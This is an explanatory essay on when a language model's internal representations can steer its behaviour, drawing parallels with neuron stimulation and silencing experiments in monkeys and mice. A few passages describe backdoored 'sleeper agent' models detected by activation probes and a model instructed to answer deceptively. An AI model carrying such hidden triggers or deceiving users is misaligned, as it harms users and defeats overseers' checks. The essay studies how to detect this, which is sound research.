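# Which internal representations of a language model can be used to steer its behaviour

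## Representations, interventions and what counts as a causal handle

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. It computes these probabilities through a series of layers, each of which produces long vectors of numbers. Researchers can detect many concepts in those vectors, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the model's tendency to refuse a request. Activation steering changes the vectors while the model runs, in order to change what it writes. It needs no retraining, and it works well for some concepts. For others it has little effect or the wrong one, even when the concept is easy to detect.

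### How a transformer turns activations into probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector $h_0$ of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

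$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the last activation equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. A vector added at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum to the end, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and it may also change what later layers compute. The way later layers use a part of an activation is its *read-out*.

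After the last layer $L$, a final matrix $W_U$ turns the activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U h_L, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "True" exceeds that of "False" by 2, the odds of "True" over "False" are $e^2$ to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, whatever the other logits are. Experimenters therefore often score a behaviour as a logit difference, such as $M = z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}}$.

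### Finding a concept in an activation

A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the projection $v^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, one such number can stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak form, which covers only some. The evidence they collect supports the weak form and includes many counterexamples to the strong one.

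The usual tool for finding a direction is a *linear probe*, a classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ scaled to unit length is the probe's direction. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

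A *mean difference* is cruder. It is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it, but it can still detect the concept very well. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) applied one to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Using prompts that ask the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, they subtracted the average activation for the answer "no" from the average for "yes". Projections onto that difference detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

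A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\, z$$

Here $z$ holds the dictionary values rather than logits, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most values to zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, is a *feature*.

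A probe is trained to predict labels, and a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations. Neither objective involves the model's output, so either method can succeed by capturing information that later layers never use.

### Changing an activation

*Steering* usually means adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. *Ablation* instead removes a direction or an SAE feature from the activation $h$. To remove a unit direction $v$, researchers set the projection of $h$ onto it to zero with $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$. To remove an SAE feature, they subtract the feature's value times its direction. Some set the projection or feature value to its average instead of zero.

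*Activation patching* replaces part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. An experimenter might store part of the activation from a run on a true statement and insert it into a run on a false statement to see whether the answer changes. If $S$ is the replaced part and $\tilde{h}_S$ its value from the other run, the effect is $M(x) - M(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})$. Patching can also mislead if the mixed activation triggers processing that does not occur in normal runs.

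Testing thousands of candidates this way is slow, so researchers often predict the result from the *gradient* $\nabla_h M$, which holds the slope of $M$ with respect to each number in the activation. For a small change $\delta$,

$$M(h + \delta) \approx M(h) + \nabla_h M \cdot \delta.$$

The predicted effect of an intervention is called its *attribution*. For steering, the attribution is $\alpha\, \nabla_h M \cdot v$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all positions and layers. The prediction extrapolates linearly from these gradients, so it can be badly wrong for large changes.

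Interventions also have *side effects*, changes in the output that nobody intended. A standard measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the change ($p$) and after it ($q$), often on unrelated text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

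### What makes a representation a handle

A representation is a *causal handle* if changing it moves a stated behaviour in the predicted way, over a stated range of contexts and with limited side effects. A vector that makes a model refuse every request is not a handle on refusing harmful ones, and a vector that works on one prompt template may not be a handle in open conversation. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models and agents, includes limited side effects in its definition of the problem. An intervention must shift the output distribution in the desired direction while leaving task-relevant behaviour unchanged, so a high score on the target behaviour alone is no evidence of successful steering.

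This definition doesn't cover how the model normally produces the behaviour. People often merge the claim that pushing a representation changes the behaviour with the claim that the model's own variation along that representation drives the behaviour in ordinary use. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how one claim can be true without the other.

Let a concept $c$ be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state hold two identical copies of it, $h = (c, c)$. The output is three times the first copy, $y = 3h_1$. A probe on $h_2$ detects the concept perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but adding 10 to $h_2$ or setting it to zero does not change the output. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is $(3, 0)$, and its second entry predicts both results.

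In the same model, the projection onto the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ is 0 on every input because the copies are always equal, so no probe can extract information from it. Steering along this direction still raises the first copy by $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$ and the output by about $2.12\alpha$.

| Direction | Value on ordinary inputs | Probe | Effect of steering by $\alpha$ | Effect of swapping in the value from a $c=1$ input when $c=0$ |
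|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, $(1, 0)$ | $c$ | perfect | $3\alpha$ | 3 |
| Second copy, $(0, 1)$ | $c$ | perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Difference, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | always 0 | chance | about $2.12\alpha$ | 0 |

Let $g = \nabla_h M \cdot v$ be the sensitivity of the behaviour $M$ to changes in the activation $h$ along a direction $v$, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the projections onto $v$ for two ordinary inputs. For small changes, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the behaviour by roughly $\alpha g$, and replacing $s$ with $s'$ changes it by roughly $(s' - s)\,g$. Steering therefore requires only sensitivity, and a large $\alpha$ can make up for low sensitivity. For the model to use the direction on ordinary inputs, the projection must also vary enough between them. A probe relies on variation in the projection that tracks the concept, and its accuracy gives no information about $g$.

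Variation and sensitivity can also change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small Pythia models. Probe scores mostly rose and stayed high, but the concentration of the loss gradient in a concept's subspace often peaked and then fell, and for some concepts it rose again.

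A representation can also affect the output in ordinary use even if intervening on it changes nothing. Suppose a model keeps three copies of $c$ and outputs three times their median. Together the copies determine the output on every input, but changing any single copy, by any amount, has no effect because the other two still agree. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an ablation does not show that the information is unused, since a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Saturation is a simpler obstacle. If the output were $3\min(h_1, 1)$, the normal change in $h_1$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 3, but pushing $h_1$ above 1 would add nothing.

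### The same gaps in real models

Research on linguistic probing recognised early that a model may contain information it doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They repeatedly trained probes for a property and removed the directions the probes found from the model's representation. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered it to 12%, compared with 56% after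 removing the same number of random directions. These tests covered only the final representation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its processing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same overall result.

In a more recent study, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by alignment with an existing truth probe, and again by the gradient of the True-minus-False logit difference. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, with a mean KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Ablating features high only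 on the probe's list flipped 6%, though it shifted the probe's score far more than ablating the shared features did. Ablating random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the flip rates were closer, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features are less inert than the second copy in the toy model.

Perfect probe accuracy also does not help in choosing where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with accuracy 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, but the largest effect of a single-layer intervention came at layer 5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth signal that a linear map recovers perfectly. In one reward-trained model, steering along this signal produced no truthful answers in 1,000 episodes at any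 of four strengths. All four were at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length, so the result does not rule out an effect at larger strengths. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some directions that detect a concept very well consistently steer the opposite way.

Evidence that a model uses a value has to come from what the model computes next. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at one written token to encode the opposite bit, without changing the visible token. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits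 of the same rank in random subspaces had this effect in about 2% of cases. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

Shih and colleagues got quite different results with ordinary steering vectors. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, and added them to prompts with scrambled demonstrations. One vector got Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and another got Llama to translate English into Spanish. The vectors recovered 54% and 82% of the gain from patching in the correct run's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between a scrambled and a correct prompt. Scaled down to natural size, they recovered 0.7% and 1.7%. Shih and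 colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the experiment shows that a large intervention can work where one of natural size does almost nothing, but not how common this is.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that steering identifies a control handle, and that the stronger claim that the model computes with the concept needs separate evidence. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported. The weaker claim may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour, provided the handle works across the contexts that matter, but explaining why a model gave a deceptive answer requires the stronger claim.

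## When stimulating neurons changes an animal's choice

Neuroscientists had to distinguish the information neurons carry from the information the brain uses long before anyone steered a language model. Recordings can show that a neuron fires more for one stimulus than for another, much as a probe shows that activations differ between two kinds of text. To test whether the rest of the brain uses that firing, experimenters stimulate neurons while the animal makes a decision. Much of this work concerns the middle temporal area (MT, or V5), a part of monkey visual cortex where most neurons respond to motion.

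### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

In the standard task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while a patch of dots flickers elsewhere on the screen. Some dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jump to random positions. The monkey then looks at one of two targets to report the direction, and gets a drop of liquid if it is correct. The percentage of dots that move together is the *coherence*. High coherence makes the task easy, and at zero coherence the monkey can only guess.

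Experimenters give the coherence a plus sign for one direction and a minus sign for the other, then plot the fraction of trials on which the monkey chooses the plus direction. This S-shaped *psychometric curve* is near 0 for strong minus motion and near 1 for strong plus motion. If the monkey is unbiased, the curve passes through one half at zero coherence.

Each MT neuron fires most for one direction of motion, its *preferred direction*, and less for the opposite one, its *null direction*. Neurons with similar preferred directions are grouped in columns, so a weak current through a fine electrode excites a cluster of neurons that mostly share a preferred direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that MT neurons are sensitive enough to the dots' motion to account for how well monkeys judge it. This makes MT a plausible source of the judgement, but the finding is evidence only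 about what the neurons encode.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) ran the causal test in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. They matched the position and direction of the dots to the preferences of the neurons at the electrode tip and applied a current of 10 microamperes (µA) on a random half of the trials. Cicmil and Krug (2015) report in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, that the monkeys chose the preferred direction more often on stimulated trials. The whole psychometric curve shifted sideways, on hard and easy trials alike, as it would if more dots had moved in the preferred direction. The liquid rewards depended only on the dots' motion, so the monkeys lost rewards whenever the current swayed them.

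Raising the current to 80 µA eliminated the directional bias and made performance worse overall. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also eliminated the bias. Cicmil and Krug suggest that the larger current adds noise and may spread beyond the chosen neurons.

In sessions with stimulation, monkeys chose the null direction more often on the trials without current than they did in sessions with no stimulation, apparently because they kept the two choices about equally frequent over a session. Their best strategy would have been to lean towards the null direction only on stimulated trials, but they did so on both kinds, which suggests that they couldn't tell which trials were stimulated.

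### A linear model of the read-out

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) pointed out that nobody knew how the rest of the brain turns the MT map of motion into a choice. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum. Let $r_i$ be the firing rate of cluster $i$ and $w_i$ its read-out weight. The monkey chooses the plus direction whenever

$$D = \sum_i w_i r_i + b > 0,$$

where $b$ covers any standing bias. Suppose that each percentage point of coherence $c$ raises $r_i$ by $k_i$, that stimulation adds $\Delta r_i$, and that the noise in $D$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $b$ set so that the unstimulated monkey is unbiased,

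$$P(\text{plus}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{K c + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i}{\sigma}\right), \qquad K = \sum_i w_i k_i,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Stimulation then moves the curve sideways by

$$\Delta c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i}{K}$$

and leaves its slope, which depends on $K/\sigma$, unchanged. This is the pattern that Salzman and colleagues found. The weight $w_i$ does the same job as the gradient in a language model. The weighted sum also makes sense of the failure at 80 µA. Extra noise raises $\sigma$ and flattens the curve, and current that reaches clusters with the opposite preference, whose weights are negative, cancels part of the sum.

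Nothing in the model ties $w_i$ to $k_i$. A cluster can respond strongly to motion and have a weight of zero.

### Equal tuning, unequal effects

Most MT neurons also respond to *binocular disparity*, the small difference between the two eyes' images that gives a sense of depth. Patches with strong disparity tuning alternate with patches that have little. Early stimulation experiments did not account for depth, which is irrelevant to the direction task, and found many sites where current had no effect. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) measured the disparity tuning of each site before stimulating it.

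They tested 102 sites in three monkeys with 20 µA. They accepted a site only if its direction tuning earned the top mark on a three-point scale along at least 300 micrometres of cortex, and they showed the dots at a depth that strongly excited the neurons there. For each site they computed a disparity tuning index,

$$\mathrm{DTI} = 1 - \frac{R_{\min} - S}{R_{\max} - S},$$

from the responses to the best and worst depths ($R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$) and the firing rate without a stimulus ($S$). A value near 0 means that depth hardly matters to the neurons, and a value near 1 means that they respond very selectively.

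At one site in monkey S, with a disparity tuning index of 0.37, stimulation had the same effect as adding 38.7 percentage points of coherence. At another site in the same monkey, with an index of 0.87, it had no significant effect. The shift was generally smaller at sites with a higher index, with a correlation of −0.69 across 38 sites in monkey S and −0.52 across 36 sites in monkey T. Disparity tuning therefore accounted for 48% and 27% of the variance in an effect unrelated to depth. In monkey R the index and the shift were essentially uncorrelated (−0.025 across 28 sites), and stimulating strongly disparity-tuned sites often biased its choices.

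The result would be trivial if disparity-tuned sites were worse at signalling direction. DeAngelis and Newsome did not have time to measure full direction-tuning curves at the stimulated sites, so they used 571 other recordings from four monkeys to check this. In those recordings, the disparity index had almost no correlation with the strength of direction tuning (0.09) or its width (0.07). At the stimulated sites, the index also had almost no correlation with how much the preferred direction varied nearby (−0.05) or with the peak firing rate (−0.09).

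Local properties of disparity-tuned patches, such as their wiring or metabolism, probably don't explain why current had less effect there. Monkey T also took part in a separate study of depth judgements, in which the effect of stimulation rose with disparity tuning (0.45 over 32 sites). The current could evidently excite those patches and bias behaviour when the monkey was judging depth.

DeAngelis and Newsome favour an explanation based on read-out, meaning which neurons the monkey relies on to make its choice. During training, the dots appeared at various depths. Neurons that are insensitive to depth respond well at all of them, so a monkey could do the task by relying on one fixed set of columns. Relying on the disparity-tuned columns as well would mean switching between columns whenever the depth changed, though using more neurons could improve performance.

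The linear model reproduces the behaviour of both kinds of monkey, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two clusters of neurons, A and B, have identical direction tuning, and each gains 1 spike per second for every point of coherence. Only B is tuned to depth, and the dots are at its preferred depth. Each cluster has independent noise of standard deviation $s$, and stimulation adds 20 spikes per second to the cluster under the electrode.

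| Weights on A and B | Shift from stimulating A | Shift from stimulating B | Noise in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 18 points of coherence | 2 points | $0.91s$ |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 points | 10 points | $0.71s$ |

A decoder trained on A would be exactly as accurate as one trained on B, whichever weights the monkey used. The uneven weights produce the pattern seen in monkeys S and T, and the even weights produce the pattern seen in monkey R. Even weights also average over more neurons, which reduces noise and should let the monkey detect weaker motion (last column). Monkey R had the lowest threshold, at 16.1% coherence, against 21.5% and 22.8% for the other two. But only one monkey showed the even-weight pattern, and noise shared between neurons would shrink the advantage.

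DeAngelis and Newsome could not rule out that only the patches without disparity tuning project to the circuits that judge motion. They considered this less likely because monkey R would then need different wiring from the others. Other experiments show that training can change which activity affects behaviour. Cicmil and Krug write that monkeys need thousands of trials before they can reliably report weak current in visual areas beyond the first, but after that they succeed in every visual area tested. In work they review, Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect currents of 6 to 10 µA in the primary visual cortex. The monkeys then became worse at seeing real stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining on the visual task restored their vision and made the current harder to detect.

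### The same current in a different context

Fixed weights alone can't explain everything about disparity-tuned sites. At one site with moderate tuning, DeAngelis and Newsome found a shift of 17 points when the dots were at the preferred depth. The effect vanished when they moved the dots to a different depth and returned at the same size when they moved them back. In the linear model, $w_i\,\Delta r_i$ does not depend on the dots' depth. Either the weight must change with the stimulus, or the current must add less useful firing when the neurons are not already responding. DeAngelis and Newsome propose that monkeys give more weight to columns that match the current stimulus. Across the 65 data sets that allowed the comparison, the effect depended more on depth at sites with stronger disparity tuning, but the correlation was only 0.37.

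The effect of stimulation also depends on the task. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Uka and DeAngelis in which MT stimulation biased coarse judgements of depth but did not bias fine ones, even though some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' fine judgements. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* reports that stimulation also biased choices less when a large reward was available, by about 30% at an example site. Stimulating the same site can therefore have a strong effect, a weak one or none, depending on conditions that leave the site's preferences unchanged.

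### Neurons that carry no detectable information about the task

All the MT sites carried the information that the task required. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) found that stimulating neurons that appeared to carry no such information also affected choices. They trained mice to compare simultaneous deflections of their left and right whiskers. Some mice learned to lick on the side of the stronger deflection and others on the opposite side, so the experimenters could distinguish a change in what the mouse felt from a change in where it licked.

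The neurons were in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, mainly those on the opposite side of the face. Gauld and colleagues had made these neurons responsive to light. When the two whisker deflections were hard to tell apart, weak light over the whole area raised by 0.17 the probability that the animal reported the opposite side. This light reached an unknown number of neurons of unknown type, so the researchers switched to a method that aims light at individual cells and records the activity of the cells around them.

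In each of 52 sessions, the experimenters chose two groups of 30 neurons, one with the highest available selectivity for whiskers on the opposite side and the other with the highest for whiskers on the same side. Stimulation made about 19 neurons per group more active on average. Stimulating either group did not change the mice's choices on average. The probability of reporting the opposite side was 0.56 without stimulation, and 0.56 and 0.58 when the two groups were stimulated. But the bias towards the opposite side grew with the number of neurons activated, with a correlation of 0.30, or about 9% of the variance. Comparing the two groups within each session, which removes differences between mice and between days, gave a correlation of 0.33.

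About 72% of the recorded neurons had no significant preference for either side, and Gauld and colleagues call them non-coding. In a regression with a separate count for each type of neuron, only the number of non-coding neurons predicted the bias, with a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for neurons that preferred the opposite side and 0.03 for those that preferred the same side. The linear model would produce this result if most neurons in the area had a small positive weight whatever their tuning, so that any additional firing counted as evidence for the opposite side.

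Like the undetectable direction in the earlier worked example, these neurons can change the output but probably contribute little to it normally, because whisker input triggers inhibition that suppresses their activity during the task. They may also code for something the task did not vary.

Gauld and colleagues' experiment had little power to detect an effect of tuning. Neurons that responded strongly both to whiskers and to the light were rare, so they had to fill their groups with weakly selective cells. They measured selectivity by the area under the curve, which researchers also use to score probes. Neurons that significantly preferred the opposite side averaged 0.72 and those that significantly preferred the same side averaged 0.31, a gap of 0.41, whereas the two target groups differed by only 0.083. Other studies that stimulated strongly tuned neurons did find an effect of tuning.

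The experimenters also did not directly set the number of active neurons, which was an outcome of the stimulation. The stimulation spread through the circuit, activating about 12 neurons outside each target group, suppressing about 20, and reducing the responses of other neurons to the whiskers by about 19%. Counts of these other neurons did not predict the bias, but the recordings covered only the upper layers of one small area. Gauld and colleagues also cite work in visual cortex where stimulating non-coding neurons worsened performance by suppressing the cells that mattered.

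### Activity that affects the next choice

A neuron can also encode a choice too late to influence it. Tsunada, Cohen and Gold (2019), in *Post-decision processing in primate prefrontal cortex influences subsequent choices*, trained two monkeys to judge whether a rapid series of tones contained more high or more low ones. They recorded from 103 neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal region that receives input from the auditory cortex. A linear classifier could decode both the choice and the strength of the evidence from these neurons, but its accuracy rose above chance only after the monkeys had committed to a choice, according to a model of their response times.

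In 32 sessions, Tsunada and colleagues applied current from the start of the sound until the monkey moved a joystick, covering the whole decision. If the neurons contributed to the choice on that trial, stimulating a site that favoured "high" should have produced more "high" responses, and sites with stronger preferences should have had larger effects. The correlation between a site's preference and the bias in choices was 0.15 on the stimulated trial, which is not significant, and 0.60 on the next trial. With so few sessions, a weak effect on the stimulated trial remains possible, and in one monkey the effect on the next choice did not appear after a rewarded "low" response. Still, an experimenter who measured only the stimulated trial would have concluded that the region had no influence on choices.

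### Estimating use from recordings alone

Stimulation reaches only a few sites at a time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate from recordings how much of what neurons encode informs behaviour. The starting point is the mutual information between the stimulus $S$ and the neural response $R$,

$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)},$$

which measures in bits how much the response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus. *Intersection information* is the part of this quantity that is also information about the animal's choice $C$. To compute it, researchers take the joint probabilities of stimulus, response and choice and separate the information that variables share from the information that each provides alone. It equals $I(S;R)$ if the animal uses everything that the neurons encode about the stimulus, and it is zero if the animal uses none of it.

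Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) used *MINT*, a software toolbox for such measures, to calculate intersection information for neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart. For single neurons, intersection information was about 90% of the stimulus information, and the gap was wider for larger groups. About 23 neurons would be enough to account for the mice's performance if judged by stimulus information alone, compared with about 34 if judged by intersection information. Both numbers are extrapolated from fitted curves, because the groups had only 20 neurons each.

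Intersection information is a stricter measure than a probe's accuracy because a neuron's information about the stimulus has to track the animal's choices, including its mistakes. But it is still correlational, so like a probe, it cannot distinguish a neuron that downstream circuits use from an identical copy that they ignore. It can also miss neurons that affect choices. A neuron that carries no information about the stimulus has zero intersection information. The non-coding neurons in the barrel cortex were close to that, yet activating them was accompanied by a change in choices.

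### Pushing along and across a coding dimension

With many neurons, coding and use can be compared as directions in the space of population activity. Let $u$ be a unit vector along which the population's response differs between two stimuli, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $u$ and the vector of read-out weights $w$. A push of size $\varepsilon$ along $u$ changes the decision variable by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$, while a push of the same size perpendicular to $u$, towards $w$, changes it by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert \sin\theta$. When $u$ and $w$ align, only the push along $u$ has an effect, but when they are 60 degrees apart, the perpendicular push has about 1.7 times the effect of the push along $u$.

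Lorenz and colleagues estimated such angles for 2,280 pairs of auditory neurons by training one classifier to separate the stimuli and another to separate the choices. Most angles were small but not zero, which is consistent with an efficient but imperfect read-out. However, the choice classifier is a kind of probe, so the direction it finds may not be the one that downstream circuits use. Only pushing activity in both directions can show whether it is. The two target groups in the barrel cortex could have provided opposite pushes along the coding dimension if they had differed more in selectivity.

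Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, came closer with a task that required monkeys to combine motion and depth. The monkeys saw a transparent rotating cylinder made of two sheets of dots, one moving left and the other right. Which way it seems to turn depends on which sheet looks nearer. Rightward motion in front means anticlockwise rotation, and rightward motion at the back means clockwise. For a decision variable that favours anticlockwise, the simplest weights are therefore

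| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward | +1 | −1 |
| Leftward | −1 | +1 |

Adding equal activity to both rightward groups, or to both near groups, changes the sum by $1 - 1 = 0$. The sum changes only if the stimulation favours a particular combination of motion and depth.

Krug and colleagues stimulated 48 MT sites in two monkeys with 20 µA. The current produced more anticlockwise reports at one site that preferred rightward motion and near depths, and more clockwise reports at another site in the same monkey that preferred rightward motion and far depths. The shift was significant at 31 sites, mostly in the predicted direction, and its median over all 48 was 0.38 of the monkeys' discrimination threshold. In two of the three monkeys that judged motion alone, stimulating disparity-tuned sites had barely changed choices. In the cylinder task, stimulating such sites was effective, and the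 effect was about twice as large as in an earlier study of simple depth judgements. Krug and colleagues suggest that fewer neurons are suited to the cylinder task, so the current reaches a larger share of them. They did not stimulate sites without disparity tuning, so they did not test the prediction that a pure motion signal has no effect on perceived rotation.

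## When silencing neurons changes choices, and how far brain evidence applies to models

Stimulation adds activity the animal did not produce, so it can reveal an influence that neurons rarely exert in normal behaviour. To test whether an animal depends on its neurons' normal activity, experimenters silence the neurons, much as researchers ablate parts of a language model. They use drugs such as muscimol, which stops cells from firing for a whole session, or light, which can act within milliseconds on neurons that have been made sensitive to it.

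### Silencing 52 sites in the mouse cortex

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, compared what they could decode from each part of the dorsal (upper) cortex with the effect of silencing it. Mice saw striped patches on a left and a right screen. They earned water by turning a wheel to bring the higher-contrast patch to the centre, or by holding the wheel still if both screens were blank.

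The researchers imaged the whole dorsal cortex and trained a decoder at each location, holding other variables constant, so the decoder for upcoming movement, for example, compared only trials with the same stimuli. They could decode the presence of a patch on one side from only two areas, visual cortex and a frontal region called the secondary motor area. By 25 milliseconds before a movement, they could decode that the mouse was about to move from most of the imaged cortex, and most strongly from primary motor and somatosensory cortex. They could not predict which way the mouse would turn the wheel from any imaged location.

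They then silenced 52 sites, one per trial, using light to excite inhibitory neurons. When the two patches had equal contrast, silencing visual cortex reduced choices of the patch on the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the frontal area reduced them by 22%. Silencing other regions did not bias choices. Across sites, the bias was proportional to how well a site encoded the opposite patch. But silencing primary motor or somatosensory cortex did not change how often the mice moved, even at nearly three times the laser power. The only effect on movement was a 21% drop in the wheel's peak speed after silencing motor cortex. Decoding accuracy therefore predicted the effect of silencing for the stimulus but not for the upcoming movement.

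Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a read-out model, a relative of the weighted sum that explains the stimulation results in monkeys. Let $V_L$ and $V_R$ be the activity of left and right visual cortex, and $M_L$ and $M_R$ that of the left and right frontal area. The evidence for a left choice is

$$Z_L = \alpha_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L,$$

with a mirror-image formula for $Z_R$. The odds of a left choice against no movement are $e^{Z_L}$ to 1, and the odds of a right choice are $e^{Z_R}$ to 1. The subscript $c$ marks the weight on the hemisphere opposite the choice, and $i$ the weight on the same side. After fitting the weights to recordings from undisturbed mice, the researchers found that $v_i$ was negative and the other three weights were positive. Activity in one side of visual cortex therefore counts against a choice towards that side, whereas frontal activity favours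 moving in either direction.

Because of this difference, silencing each area should cause different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha = -1$, $v_c = 2$, $v_i = -1$, $m_c = 2$ and $m_i = 1.5$, and that a patch on the left sets $V_R$ and $M_R$ to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The mouse then wrongly chooses right 3% of the time. Setting $V_R$ to zero raises this to 31%, because it removes the evidence against a right choice. Setting $M_R$ to zero raises it only to 4%, and most of the lost correct choices become failures to move. The mice showed a similar pattern when the researchers silenced each area in a further experiment.

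The model had not been fitted to any silencing data, so this was an independent test of its weights. However, the researchers had included only visual and frontal activity because silencing had already shown that those areas mattered, so the result doesn't show that recordings alone are enough to find the read-out. They also couldn't rule out that other regions compensated for the loss of motor cortex, or that the movement signal was spread so widely that enough of it survived silencing one site.

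### The dispute over area LIP

Compensation is central to a dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys. When a monkey moves its eyes to a target to report which way dots are moving, LIP neurons that respond to one of the targets gradually fire more as evidence for that target builds up. Many neuroscientists thought this activity was the decision being formed.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) used muscimol to silence LIP and the motion area MT in monkeys. They first measured each neuron's *choice probability*, which is the AUROC for predicting the monkey's choice from the neuron's firing when the stimulus is the same. By this measure LIP looked much more important than MT, but silencing MT affected the monkeys' choices more than silencing LIP did.

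| Area | Mean choice probability | Silencing sessions | Loss of sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7%, not significant |

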